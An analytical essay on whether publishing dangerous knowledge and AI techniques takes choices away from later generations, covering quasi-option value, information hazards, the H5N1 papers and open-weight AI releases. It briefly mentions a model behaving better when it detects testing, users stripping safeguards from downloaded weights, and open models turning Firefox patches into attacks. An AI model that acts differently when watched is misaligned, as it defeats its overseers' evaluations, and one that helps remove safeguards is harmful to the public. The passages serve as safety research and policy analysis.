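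People disagree about whether a generation may make up for a lost option with money. In *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, Page (1982) compares the living to someone who borrows a friend's house for a month. Most people would restock the fridge and mow the lawn before they left. Leaving cash instead would give the friend more choice, because he could decide whether he wanted the lawn mowed. Page thinks restoring what was used is fairer between generations, at least for the resource base, though he accepts close substitutes. On his view, the company's profits would not make up for the lost antibiotic, but a new antibiotic might.

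Page also sets out the economists' case for investing money. Suppose $100,000 can save two lives now through a short-term safety programme, or four lives in thirty years through a safer nuclear plant. A government could do better for both generations than the plant would by spending half on the programme now and investing the other half at 7%. The investment would grow to about $381,000 in thirty years, enough to save seven lives if the programme still costs the same. But unlike the safer plant, this works only if people leave the money alone for thirty years and then spend it on safety.

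### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied how people should make decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to log an old forest, when they expect to learn more later. They showed that someone who ignores the prospect of learning more will go ahead too readily. Economists call the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "quasi-option value".

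Suppose a laboratory has a new method that it can publish now or after a period of testing. If it publishes now, people gain 10 in the first period. In the second period, they gain 20 if the method is safe, which has a probability of 0.7, or lose 50 if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth

$$10 + 0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 50 = 9$$

If the laboratory waits, it gives up the first 10, but it will publish only if the tests show that the method is safe. Waiting is therefore worth

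$$0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 0 = 14$$

A laboratory that forgot about the tests would make the wrong choice. Without the tests, publishing later would be worth 14 − 15 = −1, so the laboratory would expect never to publish if it waited, and would value waiting at 0. It would therefore publish at once, which it values at 9. The tests raise the value of waiting from 0 to 14, and this difference is the quasi-option value. Page makes a related criticism of many economic models, which represent decisions as a choice made today among complete futures and leave no room for later people to choose again.

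If the laboratory waits, it gives up the first gain but avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15, so publishing at once is better only if the first gain is more than 15. The first gain could be that large in an epidemic, because it includes any lives that early publication would save. If those lives raise it from 10 to 18, publishing at once is worth 17 and waiting is still worth 14.

Waiting also becomes less valuable if the plan can go wrong:

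| What might go wrong | Value of waiting | Publishing at once is better if |
|---|---|---|
| The method disappears before anyone publishes it (probability $q$) | $14(1-q)$ | $q$ is above 36% |
| The tests miss a real danger (probability $m$) | $14 - 15m$ | $m$ is above 33% |
| Someone else publishes it before the tests are finished, but too late for the first gain (probability $r$) | $14 - 15r$ | $r$ is above 33% |

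A 36% risk of loss is plausible. When Vines and colleagues asked biologists for the data behind articles from the 1990s, 47% of those who gave a clear answer no longer had the data. A laboratory that wants to wait therefore needs somewhere safe to keep the method. The risk that someone else will publish is harder to reduce, because it depends on how many others are close to the same discovery, and they may be working in secret too.

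### Harm from true information

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. Data such as a bomb's blueprint can be hazardous, but a skilled person may need only a general idea, or the news that something is possible. Drawing attention to an idea is also a hazard, even when the idea is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best.

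In one of his examples, a country has much better weapons than its rivals and invents still better ones. Its secrets may leak faster the further ahead it gets. If so, more research would extend its lead only briefly, and both sides would sooner have weapons that make wars more destructive. A country that was far superior in conventional weapons might therefore have been unwise to hurry to invent the atomic bomb, because the research would remove the option of staying in a world where its old weapons were enough.

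Bostrom lists these hazards without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of information. He also gives many of the arguments against restricting information. Ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. When only part of the truth is dangerous, the remedy may be to publish the rest. Trying to hide an idea can advertise it. The British government's attempt to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* made it a bestseller. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets owe their status to it and so have a reason to see publication as a threat. The habit of reporting the truth may also be fragile, so that a few convenient exceptions could weaken it everywhere.

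These objections are stronger against a general policy of secrecy than against a scientist who decides on her own not to describe a particular weapon, though she too may be wrong about how dangerous it is.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

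In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933 and wants to keep it secret. Few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Even if his government bans nuclear physics, students will wonder why and some will work it out. Eventually people start destroying cities. The survivors can no longer live in large cities or use electricity, and any government that keeps order needs constant surveillance to do it.

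Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

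Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. People have survived a great many inventions, which shows that black balls are not common, but they could still be rare. If one ball in a thousand were black, people would have a 37% chance of drawing a thousand balls without finding one ($0.999^{1000}$). Past survival is also limited as evidence because nobody would be left to report a black ball that killed everyone.

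The image of the urn can mislead, because how dangerous an invention is depends on what else people have invented. A method for making a virus is much less dangerous after someone has developed a vaccine. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that vulnerabilities can open and close. The order in which people publish discoveries therefore matters, and waiting can be worthwhile even for a discovery that nobody can hide forever. He also accepts that people might lose a dangerous ability. This is plausible for real nuclear weapons, which seem to depend on skills that can die out, but hardly plausible for a bomb that any student could assemble.

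The remedy is the most controversial part of the argument, since much better policing and global government could themselves take away important choices. A reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the hypothesis, points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if someone discovers a particular kind of black ball, such as an easy way to cause a pandemic that kills billions. Still, he thinks some surveillance systems would have to be in place before the discovery. In his earlier paper, Bostrom mentions the fear that even if we trust the government that builds such a system, we may not be able to trust the governments that inherit it.

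### The bird flu papers

The best-known dispute about whether to publish a dangerous finding began in 2011. The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

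In December 2011 an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general results but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board feared that someone might release such a virus, deliberately or by accident. Supporters of full publication replied that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and help other scientists work on vaccines. They also doubted that leaving out the details would help much, because skilled virologists could probably work out the method. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference, so people already knew it was possible. The board could still limit what Bostrom calls the data hazard, but not the idea hazard.

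The board's first recommendation kept more options open than full publication would have, because the journals could print the details later but couldn't take them back once printed. In January 2012 leading flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay. Nobody had a workable way to send the details missing from the partial version only to the scientists who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised papers and new evidence, including that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. It then supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June.

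The delay of several months seems to have been worthwhile, because the board learned something that changed its members' minds and H5N1 did not cause a pandemic in the meantime. It is harder to say whether the final decision was right. No misuse of the papers has come to light, but this is weak evidence about a risk that everyone hoped was small. The dispute also started after the viruses had been made, so a decision about publication could not prevent a laboratory accident with them.

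### Whether faster science is worth the risk

The bird flu dispute concerned two papers, but the same question arises for science as a whole. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) examines whether people would be better off if the world paused science for one year. Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, assumes that science will eventually let small groups engineer deadly viruses. A pause would delay the start of this "time of perils" by a year.

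He starts with a parent whose child will be born just as the perils begin. Let $d$ be the extra chance that any given person dies each year because of them, and let $U$ be the value of a lifetime. Without a pause, the child faces one more dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected loss is $2dU$. Science takes so long to benefit people that only the grandchild gains from the extra year of research. Clancy estimates that it makes the grandchild's life 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life. The parent should therefore prefer not to pause if

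$$2d < 0.125\% + 0.261\%$$

or if $d$ is below about 0.2%.

The full model covers the whole world population. These are some of its main inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Time until the perils begin | 15 years |
| Time until research benefits the average person | 74 years |
| Yearly income growth from science and technology | 1%, or 0.75% for one year after a pause |
| Share of gains in life expectancy that come from science | 56% |
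| Yearly chance that the world changes too much for past trends to apply | 2% |
| Extra yearly risk of death, according to superforecasters | 0.0021% |
| Extra yearly risk of death, according to biosecurity experts | 0.0385% |

The 74 years consist of 20 years to turn a discovery into a technology and 54 years for it to spread. A virus could spread around the world within months, so the harm may come long before the benefits. Clancy derived the two estimates of risk from a forecasting tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term predictions, debated with 14 biosecurity experts.

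In the more realistic of his two main versions, spending a dollar on science does 68 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year if the superforecasters are right, and 48 times as much if the experts are right. Science would do more harm than good only if $d$ were above about 0.13%, more than three times the experts' estimate. So even a great many ordinary deaths don't change the answer.

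Extinction can change it, because it would also take away everything that people might have had afterwards. Clancy puts the yearly risk of extinction during the perils at 1 in 625,000 on the superforecasters' view and 1 in 4,375 on the experts' view. His figures imply that a year of science is worth roughly 3% of all the wellbeing that people now enjoy in a year, on the superforecasters' view. A 1 in 625,000 chance of losing the future cancels this gain if the future is worth

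$$0.03 \times 625{,}000 \approx 19{,}000$$

years of the world's present wellbeing. If the experts are right, the future has to be worth only about 95 years. The sign of the result therefore depends on how likely extinction is and how much the long-term future is worth. Someone who discounts later wellbeing by 1.4% a year would value a future like the present, with steady growth, at about 95 years. Anyone who discounts it less should prefer the pause if the experts are right.

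Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates. People who were better at predicting what others in the tournament would say tended to expect less risk. Those who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid strike, which suggests a general pessimism. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. Even if they are, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case a pause would only sacrifice benefits. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would lower the risk, for example by producing defences sooner and so shortening the period of danger. Together, these estimates imply about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

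But a 6% chance can decide the matter if the loss is large enough. Multiplying it by the experts' yearly risk gives a chance of about 1 in 70,000, which would outweigh the benefits of a year of science if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing. This calculation ignores cases in which faster science makes people safer, so the true threshold may be higher. Clancy admits that the 6% could dominate the decision, but he declines to do the full calculation because he doesn't trust a model so far from historical experience. He recommends that funders speed up science and reduce its dangers as two separate goals.

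That assumes people can reduce the dangers without slowing everything else. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate for long, and that secrecy works for perhaps five years. Clancy answers that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

His estimates are also averages over all of science. He makes an exception for fields with unusually obvious risks, such as gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new abilities and includes the bird flu experiments. A paper in such a field could be far riskier than average, so high average returns are a poor reason to publish it.

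## What later people gain when AI techniques are published

A developer who has built an AI system can release five different things: papers and algorithms, code, trained weights, training data, and any results the system has found. Each lets later people do something different. Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory trains a model to predict which molecules will kill bacteria:

| What the laboratory releases | What a later researcher can do with it |
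|---|---|
| Papers and algorithms | Build a model of the same kind, for antibiotics or something else, without having to discover the method |
| Code | Repeat the procedure exactly, including choices the papers leave out, and look for mistakes in it |
| Weights | Run the model without paying to train it, adapt it to a new disease, and study how it works inside |
| Training data | Find out why the model fails on some bacteria, correct the data, and train a better one |
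| Results | Test the molecules that the model picked out, without running it or knowing how it works |

If a laboratory used AI to find new antibiotics and published the drugs but not its method, the drugs might save lives for decades. But once bacteria became resistant to them, later researchers could not use the method to look for more.

Few developers release a model's papers, code, weights and training data together. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, did so in November 2025 with its language model Olmo 3. The code covers data preparation, training and testing, and the institute also published copies of the model saved at different stages of training. An outsider who thinks the model learned something false can therefore look for the documents responsible, remove them, and continue training from an earlier copy instead of starting from scratch.

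### What biologists did with AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Google DeepMind released the code and a public database of predicted shapes in 2021. According to the company's own review, *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), the database grew from 360,000 structures to 214 million in 2022. A biologist can use the database's prediction if her protein is listed there, but she has to run the model herself if she has designed a new one.

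The review also counts about 850 entries from papers that used AlphaFold in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally measured structures. The count stops in January 2023, so experimenters took up the method within two years, while 54 years passed before Radon's theorem was used on a patient. But nobody knows how many of those structures the experimenters would have worked out without AlphaFold.

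*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examines whether AlphaFold led structural biologists to work more often with computer scientists. It finds no clear effect in 2020, as would be expected if the code came out in 2021, and an effect that shrinks between 2022 and 2024. The study attributes the decline to tutorials, a web version and simpler tools such as OpenFold, which let biologists use the method on their own. If that is right, the decline is encouraging, because a technique is easier to pass on when people can use it without an expert's help. Later researchers can also add to a partial release. OpenFold's developers, for example, rewrote AlphaFold and supplied the training code that DeepMind had left out.

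DeepMind could train AlphaFold because biologists had been depositing protein structures in the open Protein Data Bank for decades, mostly without any thought of AI.

### Who builds on open models

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. They looked more closely at 2,875 of the most popular ones:

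| Share of downloads | 2022 or earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69% | 37% |
| Models from unaffiliated individuals | 17% | 39% |
| Models with available training data | 79% | 40% |

Much of the shift towards individuals began in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers released its weights. Models of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year. Volunteers made thousands of small add-ons for it, many for particular artistic styles. They could do this because they had the weights and did not need a company's approval. Newcomers also did most of the extra research that followed when DuPont dropped its conditions on laboratory mice.

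People who can download a model can't always run it. The mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so most people evidently still use small models. Some groups help by repackaging large models for cheaper hardware, often by storing each weight less precisely. A model stored at half a byte per weight instead of two takes up a quarter of the space. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year.

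Downloads are a poor measure of discovery, because one person may download a model and never open it while another uses it to find a drug. Longpre and colleagues also cite estimates that open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy as closed models, but that closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Lower cost alone therefore doesn't lead most people to choose an open model.

The fall in available training data may matter more to later people than who makes the models. A researcher needs a model's training data to check whether it did well on an exam because it had seen the questions. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models more often than fully open ones, though developers may be releasing as many fully open models as before while other releases grow faster.

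Weights are enough for other kinds of safety research. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it. If she has the weights, she can alter the part of the model that seems to detect tests and see whether its behaviour changes. A company's website would show her only the model's answers, and the company may replace the model before she finishes. If she works on a downloaded copy, someone else can repeat her experiment in ten years.

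### How laboratories came to publish less

When Nick Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he knew of no earlier academic work on whether AI developers should be open. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest methods at conferences and posted them online, sometimes with code. He thought one reason was that talented researchers wanted a reputation and preferred employers who let them publish. Paul David gave a similar explanation for why scientists publish.

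Bostrom expected openness to do good in the near term, because one person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it. His long-term analysis depends on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if openness brings the benefits of advanced AI sooner, some people will live to enjoy them who would otherwise have died first. Someone who gives equal weight to every later generation would see speed as mainly benefiting people alive now. They would have much less reason to care about a few years' delay, and should care more about avoiding a disaster that destroys humanity's future.

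He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good for both groups. He was less sure about sharing code and scientific ideas, partly because a closer race between developers could make it impossible for any of them to pause.

The leading labs have since become much more secretive about their methods. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the critic Gary Marcus asked how the model differed from earlier ones, what each problem had cost and what data OpenAI had used. The company had disclosed none of this. Other developers still release model weights, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data.

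### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had largely produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, and versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

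OpenAI shared its math results but kept the method closed. It did not release the model or give a date for doing so. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

Withholding a technique does less harm in mathematics than it would in most fields, because people can check a proof and build on the result without knowing how anyone found it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that an earlier AI-generated disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture has already inspired further work. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the October release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him some technical difficulties.

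But mathematicians cannot use the manuscripts to attack the next problem the way the model attacked these. They also cannot test OpenAI's account of how it got the results. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model.

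Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the number of problems the model attempted. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest it failed to solve and how many it solved in ways that OpenAI considered too minor to publish. A list of failures would help later researchers see what the method is bad at and avoid using it on similar problems.

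### What outside checking has found

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, but a later article, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

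Seventeen manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that counts only what people had found within days. In late November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

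A Lean check is also useful only if the code matches the claim. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, with both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not match, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

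Many of the October manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Kim doesn't know whether anyone yet understands the Hodge proof that helped him, and nobody has finished checking it.

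A few mathematicians understood Radon's theorem long before hospitals used it, but a theorem can also be used before anyone understands its proof. If a computer has checked such a proof, the people who inherit it can rely on the theorem, but they can't easily adapt the argument to a new problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release called publication "a first step" towards human understanding. The group also stressed that its advice was not an endorsement of the results.

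### What secrecy takes away

Keeping a technique secret can also take choices away from later people, because whoever controls the best systems may make decisions for everyone else. AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that proprietary systems will soon control what information people see. He considers this a greater short-term danger than any catastrophe from the misuse of open models. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to build very advanced AI. Bostrom notes that OpenAI's founders gave this fear as a reason for openness.

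Secrecy favours large laboratories because each laboratory must then make every discovery itself. Suppose an advanced system requires three separate ideas, and a large laboratory is three times as likely as a small one to find any given idea. If neither can read the other's work, the large one is $3^3 = 27$ times as likely to find all three. Publishing two of the ideas reduces that advantage to a factor of three, because only one idea is left to find.

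Bostrom points out, however, that if everyone has the same algorithms, access to computing power and data matters more. Openness might then leave control with people and governments who are already rich and powerful. Longpre and colleagues' figures support part of this concern, because most downloads are of models that are tiny by current standards.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. If each reader has an independent 5% chance of spotting an error, the chance that at least one finds it is 23% with five readers and 92% with fifty. Hansen's team could compare the Navier–Stokes paper with its code because OpenAI had published both. The same check was not possible for a later result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists approved and published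 about a million lines of Lean code in November. The 1,147-page written proof remained private, and the committee did not claim to understand it fully.

Publishing hundreds of manuscripts at once weakens this advantage, because the same few experts have to divide their time among them. Sharing fewer results with clearer explanations might expose more of the errors.

A secret method can also disappear with the company that holds it. The 722 manuscripts could survive in thousands of copies, while the model that produced them might exist only on OpenAI's computers. Still, other people may rediscover a lost method. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. 72news.ru cites a report that researchers have since verified the proof. OpenAI is evidently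 not the only company whose models can do research mathematics, so losing its method would probably delay later mathematicians more than stop them.

Closed AI systems could also make people outside the companies more secretive. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers may therefore stop sharing promising ideas, which Tao thinks would seriously damage mathematics in the long term. Releasing the models would not necessarily prevent this, because anyone with enough computing power could then try to solve the problem before the original researchers.

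### Access to AI as an intergenerational right

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyone should have a legal right to use AI. The paper argues that because companies train AI on texts, images and research that the public has produced over many decades, they should not sell the benefits only to people who can afford them. This reasoning resembles that of Léon Bourgeois and of Alperovitz and Daly. The paper also compares AI to public libraries and points out that even patents and copyrights expire.

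They call the right intergenerational because AI also uses energy that later people will need. They imagine 1.47 billion phones each making 60 AI requests a second, or about 5.3 trillion requests a minute. This is far too high as a forecast because it assumes that all the phones peak at once, but their argument requires only that demand grow faster than the supply of power. They expect companies to respond by raising prices and restricting access. They would prefer rules that share the available use fairly and limit the energy it consumes.

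Crowcroft and colleagues discuss access to what AI systems produce. They leave open whether developers should release the systems themselves. A company could respect the right by offering everyone a cheap chatbot while keeping its weights, data and methods secret. For example, OpenAI has promised 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. They can ask the models questions, but they cannot keep a copy, inspect it or train a better one, and OpenAI could end the offer.

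Releasing the weights would not guarantee the right either, because a school with slow computers cannot run a large model even if the download is free. Releasing them could also make energy limits harder to enforce. A government can require a few companies to report how much electricity their data centres use, but it would struggle to monitor everyone who runs a downloaded copy.

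## What choices later people lose when AI techniques are published

Once many people have copied an AI technique or a trained model, nobody can in practice withdraw it. How much this limits later generations' choices depends on what people do with their copies and on what would have happened without the release.

Someone who reads how to train a model still has to pay for the training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at the prices of the time. Someone who downloads a model's weights avoids that cost, and can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. Most of the evidence on harm is therefore about weights. But a technique may matter more in the long run, because later developers can use it in any number of new models, with or without safeguards.

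### Harms that later people must guard against

A release can force later people to defend themselves against something they otherwise wouldn't have had to think about. The clearest case so far is sexual images of real people made without their consent. People already made these with Photoshop, but Kapoor and colleagues found that open image generators had made the problem considerably worse. One skilled person can adapt a model to depict a particular victim and pass it on to people with no skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone. Like the volunteers who made add-ons for Stable Diffusion, the people who make these images need nobody's approval.

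Kapoor and colleagues think stopping such models from spreading is generally not feasible. Better safeguards in future models won't solve the problem either, because people can keep using the old ones. Platforms can still take the images down, and the police can pursue people who distribute models adapted for this purpose. But later generations will have to keep paying for the moderators and police, and some victims will be harmed anyway.

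Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, concluded in 2024 that open models added little risk from software that finds security weaknesses, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI to find and repair weaknesses first. This assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would pay to use them.

That assumption holds for some defenders. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their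 tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about the organisations they have in mind, since Hugging Face employs many people who know how to use an AI model and most hospitals do not.

### Rules that work only while few people hold a capability

Governments often regulate a technology through the few companies that supply it. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can check who its customers are, filter their requests and close their accounts, and a law can require it to do so. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers lose these controls when they release a model's weights.

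One example is the labelling of AI-generated content. A company can put a hidden mark in every video its model makes so that others can recognise the video as artificial, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the mark out. If voters in 2035 want every artificial video to carry a mark, their parliament can pass a law requiring it, but the law will have little effect on the models already on people's computers.

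Published techniques can also make rules harder to enforce. Suppose a government inspects every training run that costs more than $100 million, because only runs of that size produce dangerous systems. Someone then publishes a technique that cuts the cost of such a system from $200 million to $20 million. The government can lower its threshold to $10 million, but it will have to inspect many more developers. After a few more techniques like this, the inspectors may be unable to keep up.

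Defenders of openness can answer that rules should target what people do, not what they own. Fraud, for example, is illegal no matter how many people own printers. Websites that host models can also delete dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped guide, describes such deletion as a significant barrier to many casual users, though not to determined ones. Because the largest models need expensive hardware, governments can still regulate the data centres that run them.

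Hardware costs do not prevent misuse for long. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. Laws against misuse last longer, but they work by punishing people afterwards, which is little help if the harm is a pandemic.

Governments also don't use some of the options they have now. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary review of cyber risks covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones. Open models are the only kind that nobody can withdraw if a later review finds a problem.

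### Depending on whatever spread first

When a technique is free, programmers write software for it, universities teach it, and companies design chips that suit it. People who later find a better technique may not be able to afford to replace all this.

Low prices encourage the same dependence. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. They included the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar ability. On tasks that both could reliably solve, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Savings that large give companies an obvious reason to build their products on the open model.

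Everyone who builds on an open model inherits its flaws. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model. Its developer discovers a weakness and publishes a fix, and 90% of the companies install it. The other 100 remain exposed, and the developer may not know who they are. With a closed model, the developer could have fixed it for everyone at once. Kapoor and colleagues cite as a warning the Meltdown and Spectre attacks on computer hardware, which were so serious because much of the world relied on the same few kinds of processor.

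But closed models create dependence too, and usually a worse kind. A hospital must replace a closed model when the company retires it, but can keep running its own copy of an open one. Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to lead to more variety, because users can alter them. Tse and colleagues exclude systemic risks to society from their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make these risks worse than closed weights do. Z.ai helped write that framework and releases open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but cases that contradict the conclusion are hard to find.

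If everyone adopts the first good AI technique to be published, some alternatives may never be invented. Laboratories that cannot read each other's work may develop different ways of building AI, which later people could then choose among. The loss from publication is hard to measure because nobody can observe the techniques that people would otherwise have invented.

### Less time to prepare

People can often cope with a new danger if they have time to prepare. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time". While only a few companies have the most capable systems, defenders with access can use them to look for weaknesses and repair them. Attackers may later get the same abilities from an open model, without the safeguards. If a leading company published its best model or the method for building it, defenders would lose most of that time.

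A recent example involves the web browser Firefox, whose developers work in public. The code that fixes a security weakness can therefore appear online before users receive the update, and anyone can study the fix to try to work out the weakness. On 29 October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's newer open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

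Firefox's developers can respond by sending out updates faster or by hiding each repair until users have it. Hiding repairs would make open software a little less open. In this case, publishing AI techniques makes it riskier for other people to share their software repairs.

Extra time is useful only if people use it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little evidence on whether most measures to make society more resilient to AI would work. Known funding commitments for these measures are in the tens of millions of dollars each, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Some defenders also have no access to the best closed models, so they can't start testing their own systems until someone releases an open one.

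### The harm that one release adds

A release takes a choice away from later people only if they would otherwise have kept it. For this reason, many researchers now assess an open model by its marginal risk, the harm that its release adds to what people can already do. The idea comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who ask six things about any kind of misuse:

1. Who might do it, and how?
2. How much of it happens already?
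3. What defences exist?
4. How much worse do open models make it?
5. How easily could people improve the defences?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

They applied these questions to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six left out at least part of the analysis. They acknowledge that an incomplete study doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

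The marginal risk of an open model depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose criminals in a country commit 1,000 frauds a year with ordinary internet tools, 1,200 once they can use closed AI services, and 1,230 if an open model is also published. The open model's marginal risk is 230 frauds compared with a world without AI, but only 30 compared with a world that already has the closed services. A developer deciding whether to publish should normally use the second figure, because the closed services will be available either way.

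However, comparing each release with the present can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 5%, every developer can say that its own model made little difference, but the risk will have grown by 63% ($1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this problem. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

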